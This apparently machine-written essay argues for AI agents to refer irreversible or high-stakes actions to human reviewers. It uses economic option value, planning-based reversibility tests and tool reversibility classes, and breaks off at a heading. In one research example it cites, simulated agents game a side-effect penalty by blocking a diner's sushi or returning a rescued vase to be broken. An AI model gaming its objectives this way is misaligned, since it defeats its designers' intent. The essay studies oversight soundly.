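# Referring irreversible and high-stakes actions to humans instead of detecting new value questions

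## Why an AI might refer by consequences instead of by novelty

An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model with some software around it, that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages, placing orders or operating equipment. Each action is called a tool call. Developers who do not want an agent to decide everything on its own can have it stop before an action and pass the decision to a person. This is called a referral. The person, called the reviewer, can approve, change or reject the action.

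An agent's trigger is the condition that makes it refer an action to a human. A trigger can miss an action that the agent should have referred, or it can raise a false alarm, a referral that nobody needed and that takes some of the reviewer's time and attention. An agent that refers every tool call has no misses but is close to useless. For moral matters, an agent could handle familiar work itself and ask when something new comes up, but it would miss some new cases because they look familiar to it. This is a reason to consider what an action would do as well as how unfamiliar the case seems.

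### What makes a value question unsettled

A value question is unsettled when the guidance people have given, and the concepts they expressed it in, do not determine an answer. The same problem is common in law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a legal concept's core of settled meaning from the penumbra of doubt around it, and *Metis AI* (2026) applies this distinction to tasks that people might give to AI. In the penumbra, the text of a norm does not determine how to apply it, so the community has to settle that through its continuing practice.

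Changes in the world can also make it unclear how a concept applies, even if no one changes the concept. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which worked because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Medicine then made it possible to stop a patient's heart without the other two following. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The definition still classifies their patients as dead, and nothing in it indicates that this classification is out of date.

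Other questions stay open even when people have all the relevant facts and concepts, because they hold values that they cannot rank against each other. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that people have reason to distrust the judgement of an agent that never finds such choices hard, because it acts as if their incomplete preferences were complete.

One unsettled question about brain organoids is whether they could ever come to feel pain. Researchers grow these millimetre-sized clusters of human brain cells from stem cells to study development and disease. Collins, in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*, describes a meeting of more than 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others at Asilomar in November 2025. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), a British advisory body, concluded that organoids do not at present have the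 biological complexity associated with sentience. It also found no shared understanding of what safeguards are appropriate or where red lines should lie.

One reason to want an AI to hand such questions to people is that people ought to decide them. Sergiu Pasca, a Stanford neuroscientist who helped organise the Asilomar meeting, told Collins that the research community "cannot and should not" answer the ethical questions on its own. If neuroscientists should not settle these questions among themselves, laboratory software certainly should not settle them by default when it clears a shelf. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) makes the more general point that agents that recognise ethical dilemmas and defer leave people in charge of their own morality.

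In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith gives a reason for even an AI that is very good at ethics to consult humans. There may be no single correct way to extend a moral practice to a new case (he mentions the use of pigs in medical experiments), but people may still care that it is extended in their way, by a method they cannot spell out. If he is right, an AI cannot find the answer through cleverness alone, because the answer depends partly on the people. He adds that when an AI is unsure, it might well be able to "just ask us".

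He also gives a reason not to refer too many questions. As it becomes less clear how a concept applies, the question often matters less. Whether a self-replicating cellular automaton counts as alive may have no answer, and little depends on it. An agent that referred every borderline case would raise many false alarms. But Carlsmith's suggestion applies when the AI is genuinely unsure, and an AI can fail to be unsure in cases that matter a good deal.

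Suppose a university laboratory runs an AI assistant that keeps the inventory, schedules the equipment and discards what nobody needs. It files everything grown in a dish under "cell culture", including some brain organoids that a researcher has kept alive for months. That label is correct, since the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) describes organoids as small three-dimensional tissue cultures. People have given the assistant plenty of guidance on cell cultures, including how to feed them, when to run current through them and when to throw them away. But the assistant doesn't recognize that the organoids may raise a moral question that a dish of skin cells does not.

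### The novelty trigger and its weak point

A novelty trigger fires when the agent judges a case to be unlike those it has guidance for. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) define one precisely in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent stores each situation in which it asked a human mentor what to do, along with the mentor's answer. In a new situation, it takes the action its default policy would choose and finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor chose that action. If the distance exceeds a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer, and stores the case. Otherwise it follows its default policy. They prove that, under their assumptions, the agent comes to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often.

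The distance runs between descriptions. Write φ(s) for the agent's internal description of a situation s, meaning the features and categories that its computations have to work with. Let s1 be a dish of skin cells that the assistant once asked about, and was told to discard. Let s2 be a dish of organoids. If both come out as "cell culture, human, no open orders", then

φ(s1) = φ(s2)

and the distance between them is 0. If the default policy now proposes to discard the organoids, no positive ε makes the assistant ask. Plaut and colleagues do tighten the threshold as the planned running time grows (they set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) for T steps in an n-dimensional space). That makes the agent more careful about small differences and does nothing about a difference of zero.

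The same argument applies to any test that works only from φ, whether or not it measures distance. Such a test is some function g of φ(s), and φ(s1) = φ(s2), so g(φ(s1)) = g(φ(s2)). If the test involves chance, both dishes have the same probability of referral. A trigger cautious enough to fire on s2 also fires on s1 and on every other dish with that description. The reviewer then gets many questions about skin cells, with the one about organoids somewhere among them and nothing to indicate which one matters. The difference between the two dishes is an unrecognised novelty, meaning a morally relevant difference that the agent's concepts do not capture, so that a new case looks familiar to it.

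None of this refutes the proof, because Plaut and colleagues exclude the case by assumption. Under their local generalisation condition, reusing the mentor's answer from one situation in another makes the outcome worse by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. At distance 0 the outcome can be no worse, so advice about skin cells would have to be exactly as good for organoids. They discuss a medical case in which the cancer risk jumps as soon as a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that a good encoding would not treat a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot as similar. That is true, but the agent then needs a way of measuring distance that already reflects whatever matters. They concede that this is like requiring a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and that such a detector remains a major open problem.

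Exact equality is an idealisation, though training pushes towards it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier learns the features that separate its training classes, and nothing in training requires it to learn others. A classifier trained only on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

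*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) contains a theorem for the limiting case. Suppose an input has two independent parts, x1 and x2, and the training task depends only on x1. A representation that keeps only what the task needs then carries no information about x2. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) similarly proves that when supervised systems are trained on a single domain, such as one type of medical image, their representations lose the information about which domain an input comes from. In the laboratory, x1 would be the information needed for feeding and storage, and x2 would be whether the tissue has begun to organise itself like a brain.

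Independence is a strong assumption, since real organoids probably need different feeding, which would leave a trace. A large language model is also nothing like a minimal representation. Its training data includes writing about organoids, and it can explain the controversy if somebody brings it up. For such a model, the danger lies more in the description it uses when it acts. If the assistant decides from an inventory row that says "cell culture", it will treat the two dishes alike, whatever else it could have recalled about them.

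*Domain Feature Collapse* concludes that the field needs better representations more than it needs better detectors. That is sound advice when someone has spotted a gap, since adding a column for neural tissue lets the assistant tell the dishes apart, but it doesn't help when nobody has thought of the missing column.

### How this differs from ordinary uncertainty

In ordinary uncertainty, the agent knows it is uncertain. If the label on a dish has smudged and the assistant gives 60% to one cell line and 40% to another, it can ask which one it is. With the organoids, it may be 99% sure, correctly, that the dish holds cell culture, so uncertainty about the contents would not prompt it to ask.

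The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this second predicament limited awareness. They define an agent as aware of a possibility if the agent could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. They imagine a conservationist considering releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She can weigh her uncertainty about whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it does not occur to her that the moth might itself become a pest, so that possibility plays no part in her decision.

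Better confidence scores will not make an AI reliable at detecting new value questions. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) argues that uncertainty estimates stop working as safeguards when the agent's picture of the task leaves something out, because they then attach well-calibrated confidence to an incomplete picture. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish a classifier's uncertainty about which known label fits an input from its uncertainty about whether the input belongs with the training data.

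Steele and Stefánsson hold that people can still expect to become aware of something they are now missing, without being able to say what it is. In ethics there is some reason to expect this. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, notes that a society that is 95% confident in each of 15 independent practices should be only about 46% confident that none of them is catastrophically wrong. He thinks the true list is longer and includes issues that nobody has yet raised. A developer who takes this seriously still cannot tell the agent which new value questions to ask about, but can stop relying on the agent to recognise them.

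### Two remedies

Removing the need for a definition of "bad" is not enough. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from a mentor and, if pessimistic enough, almost never causes an unprecedented event within a chosen class. This includes bad events, even though nobody has told the agent what "bad" means. But an event only counts as unprecedented if the agent's record distinguishes it from earlier events. If the record shows a thousand discarded cultures, discarding another has precedent, even if that culture differs in a way the record doesn't show.

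The blanket rule goes further by requiring the AI to refer every irreversible or high-stakes action to humans, whether or not the case looks new. An action is irreversible if nobody can later restore the earlier state with the means available and without unacceptable sacrifice. Its stakes are how much could be lost if it turns out to be wrong. The reason for the rule is that people can revisit a mistake they can still undo. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies the same priority to the transition to powerful AI, where humanity need not get everything right but must avoid irrecoverable mistakes.

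The rule covers disposal of the organoids, because the assistant can know that an incinerator destroys a dish without knowing what is special about this one. The rule separates s1 from s2 no better than the novelty trigger did. The assistant refers both, along with every other culture that the laboratory could not regrow, and many of those referrals will be false alarms. The rule still interrupts the work much less than a novelty trigger cautious enough to catch the organoids, because the assistant can go on feeding, imaging and moving the same dishes without asking.

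Now suppose the assistant schedules electrical stimulation of the organoids every night for a month. The inventory lists the same dishes in the same places each morning, so checking it for irreversible changes finds nothing to refer. If organoids could feel anything, this might well be worse than the disposal. The high-stakes half of the rule does not obviously help, since the assistant will estimate low stakes if it starts by classifying the organoids as "cell culture". *Metis AI* observes more generally that a task can depend on vague or contested norms without being irreversible.

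The other remedy is to infer what people care about from the state of the world when the agent starts work, including what people have made, kept or left alone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give the example of a household robot. Alice tells the robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Breaking the vase would be a side effect, a change the agent causes that is not part of its task. But Alice has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is intact, which would be unlikely if she did not mind breaking it. The robot can infer that she does mind and go around the vase.

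Shah and colleagues offer this partly as an improvement on methods that penalise all irreversible effects, including the ones people want. The blanket rule is milder than a penalty because a reviewer can approve the action, but the AI still has to ask each time.

Organoids in a laboratory survive for months only if somebody feeds them and gives them incubator space, so their survival is evidence that someone values them. An assistant that reasoned this way would hesitate before discarding them even if it had no rule about irreversible actions. This evidence supports the belief that a person wants the organoids to keep existing, perhaps only for the data. But the assistant can infer very little from it about whether to stimulate them, because the incubator would look the same if a researcher were keeping them alive in order to stimulate them.

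## Why it can pay to ask before an action that cannot be undone

The main argument for stopping before an irreversible action comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a planner should treat a project whose environmental costs are uncertain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. They can still log the forest later if they preserve it now, but they cannot undo the logging. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, logging now has a further disadvantage, because they will be unable to act on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher argued that the planner should reduce the expected benefits of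 logging to account for this. Claude Henry also published a paper on the problem in 1974, and economists now use a phrase from its title, "the irreversibility effect".

The planner would lose what economists call option value, the value of still being able to choose after learning more. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this value does not depend on a dislike of risk. A planner who cares only about average outcomes should still be willing to give something up to keep it.

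### A worked example

Suppose the laboratory assistant is about to clear a shelf of old dishes. The freed space is worth 10 units to the laboratory. There is a 0.1 chance that one of the dishes holds something that nobody can regrow and that later turns out to be worth 60 units. The assistant can ask the researchers first, but the delay would lose the laboratory 1 unit. For now, assume that the researchers always give the right answer.

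| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clears the shelf now | 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 |
| Asks, learns the answer, clears only if that is right | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| Asks, learns nothing, clears anyway | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Clears now, but someone can undo a mistake for 2 and give up the space | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8 |

Clearing the shelf scores 4 and leaving it alone scores 0, so an assistant that compared only those two options would clear it. Asking first scores twice as high as clearing it without asking, and all of the gain comes from the one case in ten where the answer changes what the assistant does.

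Fisher gives a general formula for this gain. Let A be the value of acting, which nobody knows until later, and let 0 be the value of leaving things as they are. Writing E for the average over the possibilities,

option value = E[max(A, 0)] − max(E[A], 0).

Here A is 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Someone who learns A before choosing gets 9 on average, and someone who must choose knowing only the average gets 4, so the option value is 5. The option value can never be negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used averages and so left this term out.

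The option value is also the largest loss from waiting that the laboratory should accept. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, similarly concluded that a firm should commit to an investment only when deferring it costs more than the information the firm expects to gain is worth. If the researchers took so long to answer that the delay caused a loss of 6, the assistant should clear the shelf without them.

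Writers on investment use "option value" in a different sense, to mean the gain from being able to postpone a decision, which in this example is 8 − 4 = 4. Fisher argues that the two measures are equivalent, while Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats them as separate concepts. In this example, the two are equal only if nothing is lost by waiting.

The last row of the table shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose the assistant moves the dishes to a borrowed incubator instead of destroying them, and someone can bring them back at a loss of 2. Then the assistant should act without asking, because acting is worth 8.8 and asking is worth 8. The same holds whenever the loss from undoing the move is below 10. As the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* also points out, there is no sharp line at which an action becomes irreversible. But the 8.8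 assumes that somebody notices the mistake while they can still undo it. If nobody realises that the dishes are organoids, being able to bring them back is worth very little.

If asking teaches the assistant nothing, it only causes delay. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve. A reviewer can still help with the organoids, even though no researcher can tell the assistant whether they could ever feel pain. She may know that the dishes contain organoids, or that a student's thesis depends on them, and she can decide to keep them until the science is clearer. The drawback is that they would take up incubator space, possibly for years.

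### When the irreversibility effect fails

The prospect of learning more is not always a reason to hold back, but Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that it is when the choice is all-or-nothing. Once the decision-maker has committed, later information is useless, so the value of committing doesn't depend on how much information is coming. Better information can raise the value of holding back but never lower it. So if holding back was already the better choice when little information was coming, it remains better when more is coming.

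Choices about how much to do are harder, because expecting to learn more does not always favor holding back. In one of Epstein's models, a planner decides how much farmland to pave over, and paves less the more they expect to learn. In another, a person divides a fixed sum between spending now and saving, and will later learn something about the return on savings. Spending is irreversible, so expecting better information is a reason to keep more money available for when it arrives. But better information also improves the person's prospects, so they can afford to spend more today. The balance depends on α, a measure of risk aversion. The person saves more if α is below 1, the same amount if α equals 1, and less if α is above 1.

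If an agent has to divide the last vial of a dead patient's tissue between this month's experiments and next month's, the prospect of better information next month is not necessarily a reason to use less now.

Economists disagree about how much these failures matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect holds more widely than Epstein's work suggests. They point out that his general condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold where the condition fails. They call the real exceptions "somewhat special and probably not empirically important". *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* defends a similar view but grants that the effect fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which is what a high α means in Epstein's savings model.

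This dispute matters little for referral, because most tool calls are all-or-nothing. The agent either sends a message or doesn't, and a dish is either incinerated or kept. Epstein's simplest result covers these cases, though he thought it too trivial to be of much interest in itself.

### The referral condition

Real reviewers make mistakes, and an agent usually has no good estimate of the chance that its action is wrong. To allow for this, let

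- p be the chance that the action is wrong in a way the agent has not recognised,
- L be the loss from going ahead wrongly, compared with not acting,
- r be the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action,
- c be the cost of asking, including the delay and the reviewer's time.

Asking changes the outcome only when the action is wrong and the reviewer catches it. That happens with probability r × p, and it saves L. The agent should therefore refer the action when

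r × p × L > c.

In the shelf example, L is 60 − 10 = 50, since stopping the clearance also gives up the freed space. With r = 1 and p = 0.1, asking is worth 5 and costs 1, which gives the same net gain of 4 as the table. If someone can undo the mistake for 2, L is 2 and asking is worth only 0.2. The condition does not need a separate term for irreversibility, because L is the whole loss when people cannot undo a mistake in time, and otherwise no more than the cost of undoing it plus any harm done in the meantime.

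The condition assumes that the reviewer never blocks a good action. If she blocks good actions with probability f, and a good action brings a benefit b, the right-hand side grows by f × (1 − p) × b. For an action worth 1,000, a reviewer who blocks one good action in a hundred adds about 10 to the expected loss from asking. How often real reviewers make either mistake is an empirical question.

When a novelty goes unrecognised, the agent's own estimate of p will be close to zero. Under a blanket rule, the developer therefore replaces the case-by-case p with a constant, p0. If c and r are also constant, only L is left to decide whether the agent refers:

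L > c / (r × p0).

With c = 5, r = 0.5 and p0 = 0.001, the agent refers everything above L = 10,000. Below that, it goes ahead.

### What a constant p0 loses

A constant is a poor substitute for p if p varies a lot. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 disposals, with 20,000 at stake in each. In 990 of them p is 0.0001, and in the other 10 it is 0.09, so the average is about 0.001. Under the blanket rule the assistant refers all 1,000. Referring a risky disposal is worth 900 and referring a safe one is worth 1, so after paying 5 per referral the laboratory gains 4,990. If the assistant could tell the two groups apart, it would refer only the 10 risky disposals, and the laboratory would gain 8,950.

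If only 2,000 is at stake in each disposal, the assistant refers none of them under the blanket rule, though referring the ten risky ones would have gained 850. The rule's threshold of 10,000 is far too high for the risky group, where it should be about 111, and far too low for the safe group, where it should be 100,000.

But this comparison is unfair to the blanket rule if the assistant cannot tell the two groups apart. When all 1,000 dishes have the same description, the assistant's best estimate of p is the average, and 4,990 is the best it can do. The blanket rule does worse than treating cases differently only when the agent's descriptions of the cases reflect differences in p.

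This suggests using p0 as a floor. If the agent's own estimate is higher than p0, because something about the case looks odd, it uses that estimate. Otherwise it uses p0. In practice this means running a novelty trigger alongside the blanket rule. The combination catches the risky cases that look risky, including small ones, but still refers many safe cases to humans.

### If every action is irreversible

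Sunstein raises an objection to any rule about irreversible actions. Time runs in one direction, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he never gets the afternoon back. An assistant that took this literally would have to refer every tool call to a human, including the one that sends the referral, because the reviewer can't recover the time spent reading it.

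Sunstein replies that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it, and that environmentalists mean only large and lasting changes for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, for example, but does not call for a special principle. On this reading, irreversibility mostly makes a serious harm more serious, and L already includes that. Feeding a dish uses up nutrient medium for good, but the laboratory can buy another bottle, so L is tiny and the assistant should not ask.

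I would not extend this reply too far if irreversibility is to remain a separate ground for referral. A rule that covers every irreversible action, however small, imposes c on people to protect things that hardly matter. A developer who accepts the referral condition should drop trivial irreversible actions from the rule.

L also does not capture some losses well. Sunstein thinks that when people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they often mean that they are losing something unique, which they do not value in the way they value money. He adds that people still make trade-offs about such things, so calling something irreplaceable does not make it infinitely valuable. People may value the patient's tissue in this way too. An agent can put a number on the tissue, but the number leaves out a good part of what people care about, which is another reason to let a person decide.

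### When waiting does the damage

The redwood example is easy because only one of the two choices is irreversible, but often both are. Sunstein notes that cutting emissions may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks, and that money spent on cleaner equipment cannot be recovered even if the threat turns out to be small. In such cases, option value alone is not enough to decide between the choices, and someone has to compare the losses.

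Suppose a freezer fails at two in the morning. The only other freezer is full, and the assistant would have to discard older samples to make room. If it waits until eight for a reviewer, everything in the first freezer thaws. The loss from asking then rises from 5 to the value of everything that would thaw before someone answers. An assistant that kept to the fixed threshold would wait and lose the samples.

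The referral condition still holds here, provided that c includes what the delay would destroy in the case at hand. Doing nothing may be the worst way to wait, and the agent can often avoid the dilemma by taking a step that keeps both options open, such as packing the samples in dry ice and then calling someone.

American courts have tried something close to a blanket rule. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects, including "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". Sunstein recounts that some appeals courts came to presume irreparable damage whenever an agency had skipped the study or done it badly, and they usually issued an injunction. Even these courts made an exception where an injunction would do irreparable harm. For example, closing a logging road could keep crews from removing diseased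 trees and let the infection spread through the national forests. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told courts to weigh the harms case by case.

That history is a much stronger argument against a blanket rule for deciding what to do than against one for deciding when to ask. An injunction stops the project, whereas a referral sends it to a reviewer, who can weigh the harms and benefits as the Supreme Court wanted and quickly approve the action. The Act works in roughly this way, since it requires officials to consider the consequences but doesn't forbid them to go ahead.

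Sunstein also describes a later opinion in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued that officials are reluctant to tear down what they have already built, so a study that arrives late may change nothing. An assistant should likewise ask about the shelf before it promises the space to someone else.

### Where p0 could come from

The weakest part of the argument is p0, the chance of a wrong that the agent, and perhaps everyone else, has failed to recognise. A laboratory that later regretted 10 of 10,000 routine disposals might set p0 at 0.001, but that count includes only the mistakes somebody eventually noticed. Williams's argument that some accepted practice is probably a moral catastrophe gives a reason to think that p0 is above zero. But his argument is about the practices of a society, and it is hard to derive a figure for a laboratory's dishes from it.

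The choice of p0 matters a great deal because the threshold is inversely proportional to it. If p0 is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the agent should refer everything above 1,000, and if p0 is 0.0001, everything above 100,000.

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends buying an option when regulators lack information about how large or likely a harm is, and taking special precautions against worst-case scenarios where catastrophe is possible. But neither principle determines how much to pay for the option, and Sunstein acknowledges in the 2008 essay that no algorithm exists for applying the first principle.

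In *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities*, Bouglet and Vergnaud study a decision-maker who has no probabilities and uses maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. They find that this does not necessarily lead to more flexible decisions than maximising expected utility. Maximin does badly in the shelf example. The worst outcome is −50 for clearing the shelf, 0 for leaving it alone, and −51 for asking a fallible reviewer, because she may miss the problem and the delay adds a further loss of 1. A maximin assistant would therefore always leave the shelf alone if it could, and if it had to choose between clearing and asking, it would clear.

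A more practical reply is to work backwards. The laboratory decides how many referrals its staff can read with care, sets the threshold on L to produce about that many, and calculates the p0 that would justify it. If the threshold is 10,000, with c = 5 and r = 0.5, the laboratory is acting as if one in a thousand of its routine-looking actions were a wrong that nobody had recognised. That figure may not be right, but it gives the researchers something definite to argue about. If most of them think one in a hundred is closer, they should lower the threshold and find the time to read more referrals.

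## How an agent can test whether an action can be undone

The blanket rule only works if an agent can tell, before it acts, whether anyone could undo the action. The basic definition comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from one state to another. A planner describes a state as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and it adds some facts and deletes others. Write a[s] for the state that results from taking action a in state s. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, define a as reversible in s if there is some sequence of later actions π such that

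π[a[s]] = s.

If the laboratory assistant moves dish 14 from incubator A to incubator B, it can restore the earlier state by moving the dish back. If it incinerates the dish, none of its actions can recreate it.

The definition counts an action as reversible if an undoing sequence exists, even if the agent doesn't know it. For example, if the assistant sets an incubator to 37 °C, some later setting would restore the old temperature, but the assistant won't know which one if nobody recorded it. Planning has a stricter notion, uniform reversibility, which requires one fixed sequence to undo the action from every state in question. Setting the incubator to 37 °C meets this standard if the starting temperature is always 35 °C, but not if it is unspecified.

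Finding a sequence of actions that undoes an earlier one can be very hard. Morak and colleagues prove that no algorithm can settle every case in the most general version of the problem. With a fixed list of objects an algorithm exists, but the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the description. In *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, Med, Chrpa and colleagues (2024) study actions with uncertain outcomes and ask whether an agent can undo all the possible effects or whether some are permanent. A laboratory assistant will seldom need a long undoing sequence, and its harder problem is getting a correct description of what its actions do.

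### Relative reachability

A yes-or-no test treats the loss of one dish and the loss of a hundred alike. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a graded measure. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is the average of γ^N under the best available course of action, where N is the number of steps needed. If γ is below 1, states that take longer to reach count as less reachable. If γ is 1, R is the best achievable probability of ever reaching y. The penalty for being in state s_t, compared with a baseline state s′_t, is

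d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

The formula averages how much less reachable each of the |S| possible states is than it would have been from the baseline, counting any improvement as zero.

Suppose a state is defined only by which of three dishes are intact, so there are 8 possible states. The assistant can destroy dishes but not recreate them. Let γ be 1. With all three dishes intact, the assistant can reach all 8 states. After destroying one dish, it can no longer reach 4 of them, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. Destroying two dishes gives a penalty of 0.75, and destroying all three gives 0.875. A measure based only on whether the assistant could return to the original state would give a penalty of 1 in all three cases.

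The first dish adds 0.5 to the penalty and the last adds only 0.125, because the formula gives every state equal weight. But people often mind losing the last of something most. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, and perhaps learning the weights from human feedback. That would help with dishes somebody has thought about, but not with organoids labelled "cell culture".

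The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of the paper's simulated worlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner, and the agent takes it off the belt so that nobody eats it. Krakovna and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the agent had done nothing since the start. With that baseline, in another world, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

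Krakovna and colleagues' preferred baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This suits referral because a referral trigger also compares one proposed action with not taking it. An agent could compute d for each proposed action and ask a human whenever d exceeded a threshold. With this baseline, relative reachability and a related measure, attainable utility, avoided all the bad behaviours that Krakovna and colleagues tested for. But the tests used tiny grid worlds, and they tuned the penalty's size separately for each one.

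The exact measure doesn't scale, because it compares reachability between all pairs of states. Forty dishes that can each be intact or destroyed make about a trillion states. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee. The laboratory has a similar problem if the assistant feeds the organoids. To capture delayed effects, the measure compares futures in which the agent does nothing further, and unfed organoids soon die in all of them. The penalty for discarding them then reflects only the few days they would have survived. A better baseline for the laboratory would be to continue the usual feeding.

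### Learning what can be undone

An agent that lacks a reliable description of its actions can try to learn from experience which ones it can undo. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to do a task and to reset the scene afterwards, learning both skills at once. In the simplest version, the reset skill also provides an estimate of how likely a reset is to succeed after a given action. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot drops the action and starts resetting. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of resets that would have needed a human by 78%. A simulated robot learning to push a puck needed half as many of these manual resets as it did with the standard method.

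Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found a way to learn reversibility without practising resets. They trained a neural network on shuffled pairs of observations from an agent's past to predict which came first. If an intact vase always comes before a broken one, breaking it is probably irreversible. If two observations come in either order about equally often, the agent can probably go back and forth between them. The agent then rejected any action whose estimated reversibility was below a threshold and tried another. In a world where walking on grass permanently spoils it, the agent learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass, though it learned more slowly.

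The order of events also depends on the agent's habits. An assistant that has always archived finished protocols and never reopened one might conclude that archiving is irreversible, because it has only seen the events in that order. Grinsztajn and colleagues recognised this problem and relied on agents whose behaviour changes during training and is partly random.

Later work added human help and a way of undoing mistakes. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, had an agent learn from human labels which states it could not recover from, so that it could call a person when it got stuck. On difficult object-handling tasks, it needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million steps of training. They call a state "irreversible" if the agent cannot recover from it alone, as when a robot arm pushes an object off a table and a person has to pick it up. A person can fix that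 afterwards, but cannot restore an incinerated dish. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, dropped the neural network and tracked how often the agent returned to a state within K steps of leaving it. They also let the agent step back from a bad move, which reduced falls in a simulated cliff-walking task by over 99.8%. Most of the benefit came from stepping back, which is easy in a simulator.

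All these methods learn from records of what happened after an action, and often from the agent's own mistakes. A simulated robot can fall off a cliff thousands of times without real damage, but the laboratory does not want its assistant to learn that incineration is irreversible by burning things it should have kept.

### Reversibility classes

For software tools, people can instead write down in advance what each tool does and what it would take to undo it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) treats an effect as reversible only if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot. *L3M* (2026) rates a tool by its possible effects, and allows it to be declared harder to undo than those effects imply but never easier. *POLAR* (2026) instead searches for later calls that would reverse the one the agent proposes.

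*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) presents the most detailed scheme so far. It defines five classes and applies them to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to AI models.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
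| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act autonomously | 115 (21.5%) |

An action belongs in class R1 only if the earlier state can be restored exactly. This requires that someone recorded that state in full, that the agent can already write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log that records every change may meet only the first requirement.

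The software classifies a call by looking up the tool in a registry and checking the call's arguments against rules that can place narrower uses of the tool in a different class. The worst effect that applies decides the class. A laboratory can override the class if it documents the reason. For example, it can lower a private file edit to R1 if the software confirms that it has saved a copy before each edit. If saving fails, the original class applies again.

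A tool that the registry doesn't cover gets class R4 unless its maker is trusted and has described its effects. This default is a kind of novelty trigger, but it is much easier to build than one for new moral questions, because a tool's name is either in the registry or not. It doesn't help when a familiar tool is used in a new situation, such as when the usual disposal command is applied to organoids. The agent would then refer the action to a human only if the disposal tool already had a high class.

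The classes also need adjusting for a laboratory. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to physical states in R3, so by default the assistant would have to ask before every feeding. The laboratory would need to write overrides for feeding, imaging and moving dishes, and whoever wrote them would decide in advance which changes matter.

### How reliable the labels are

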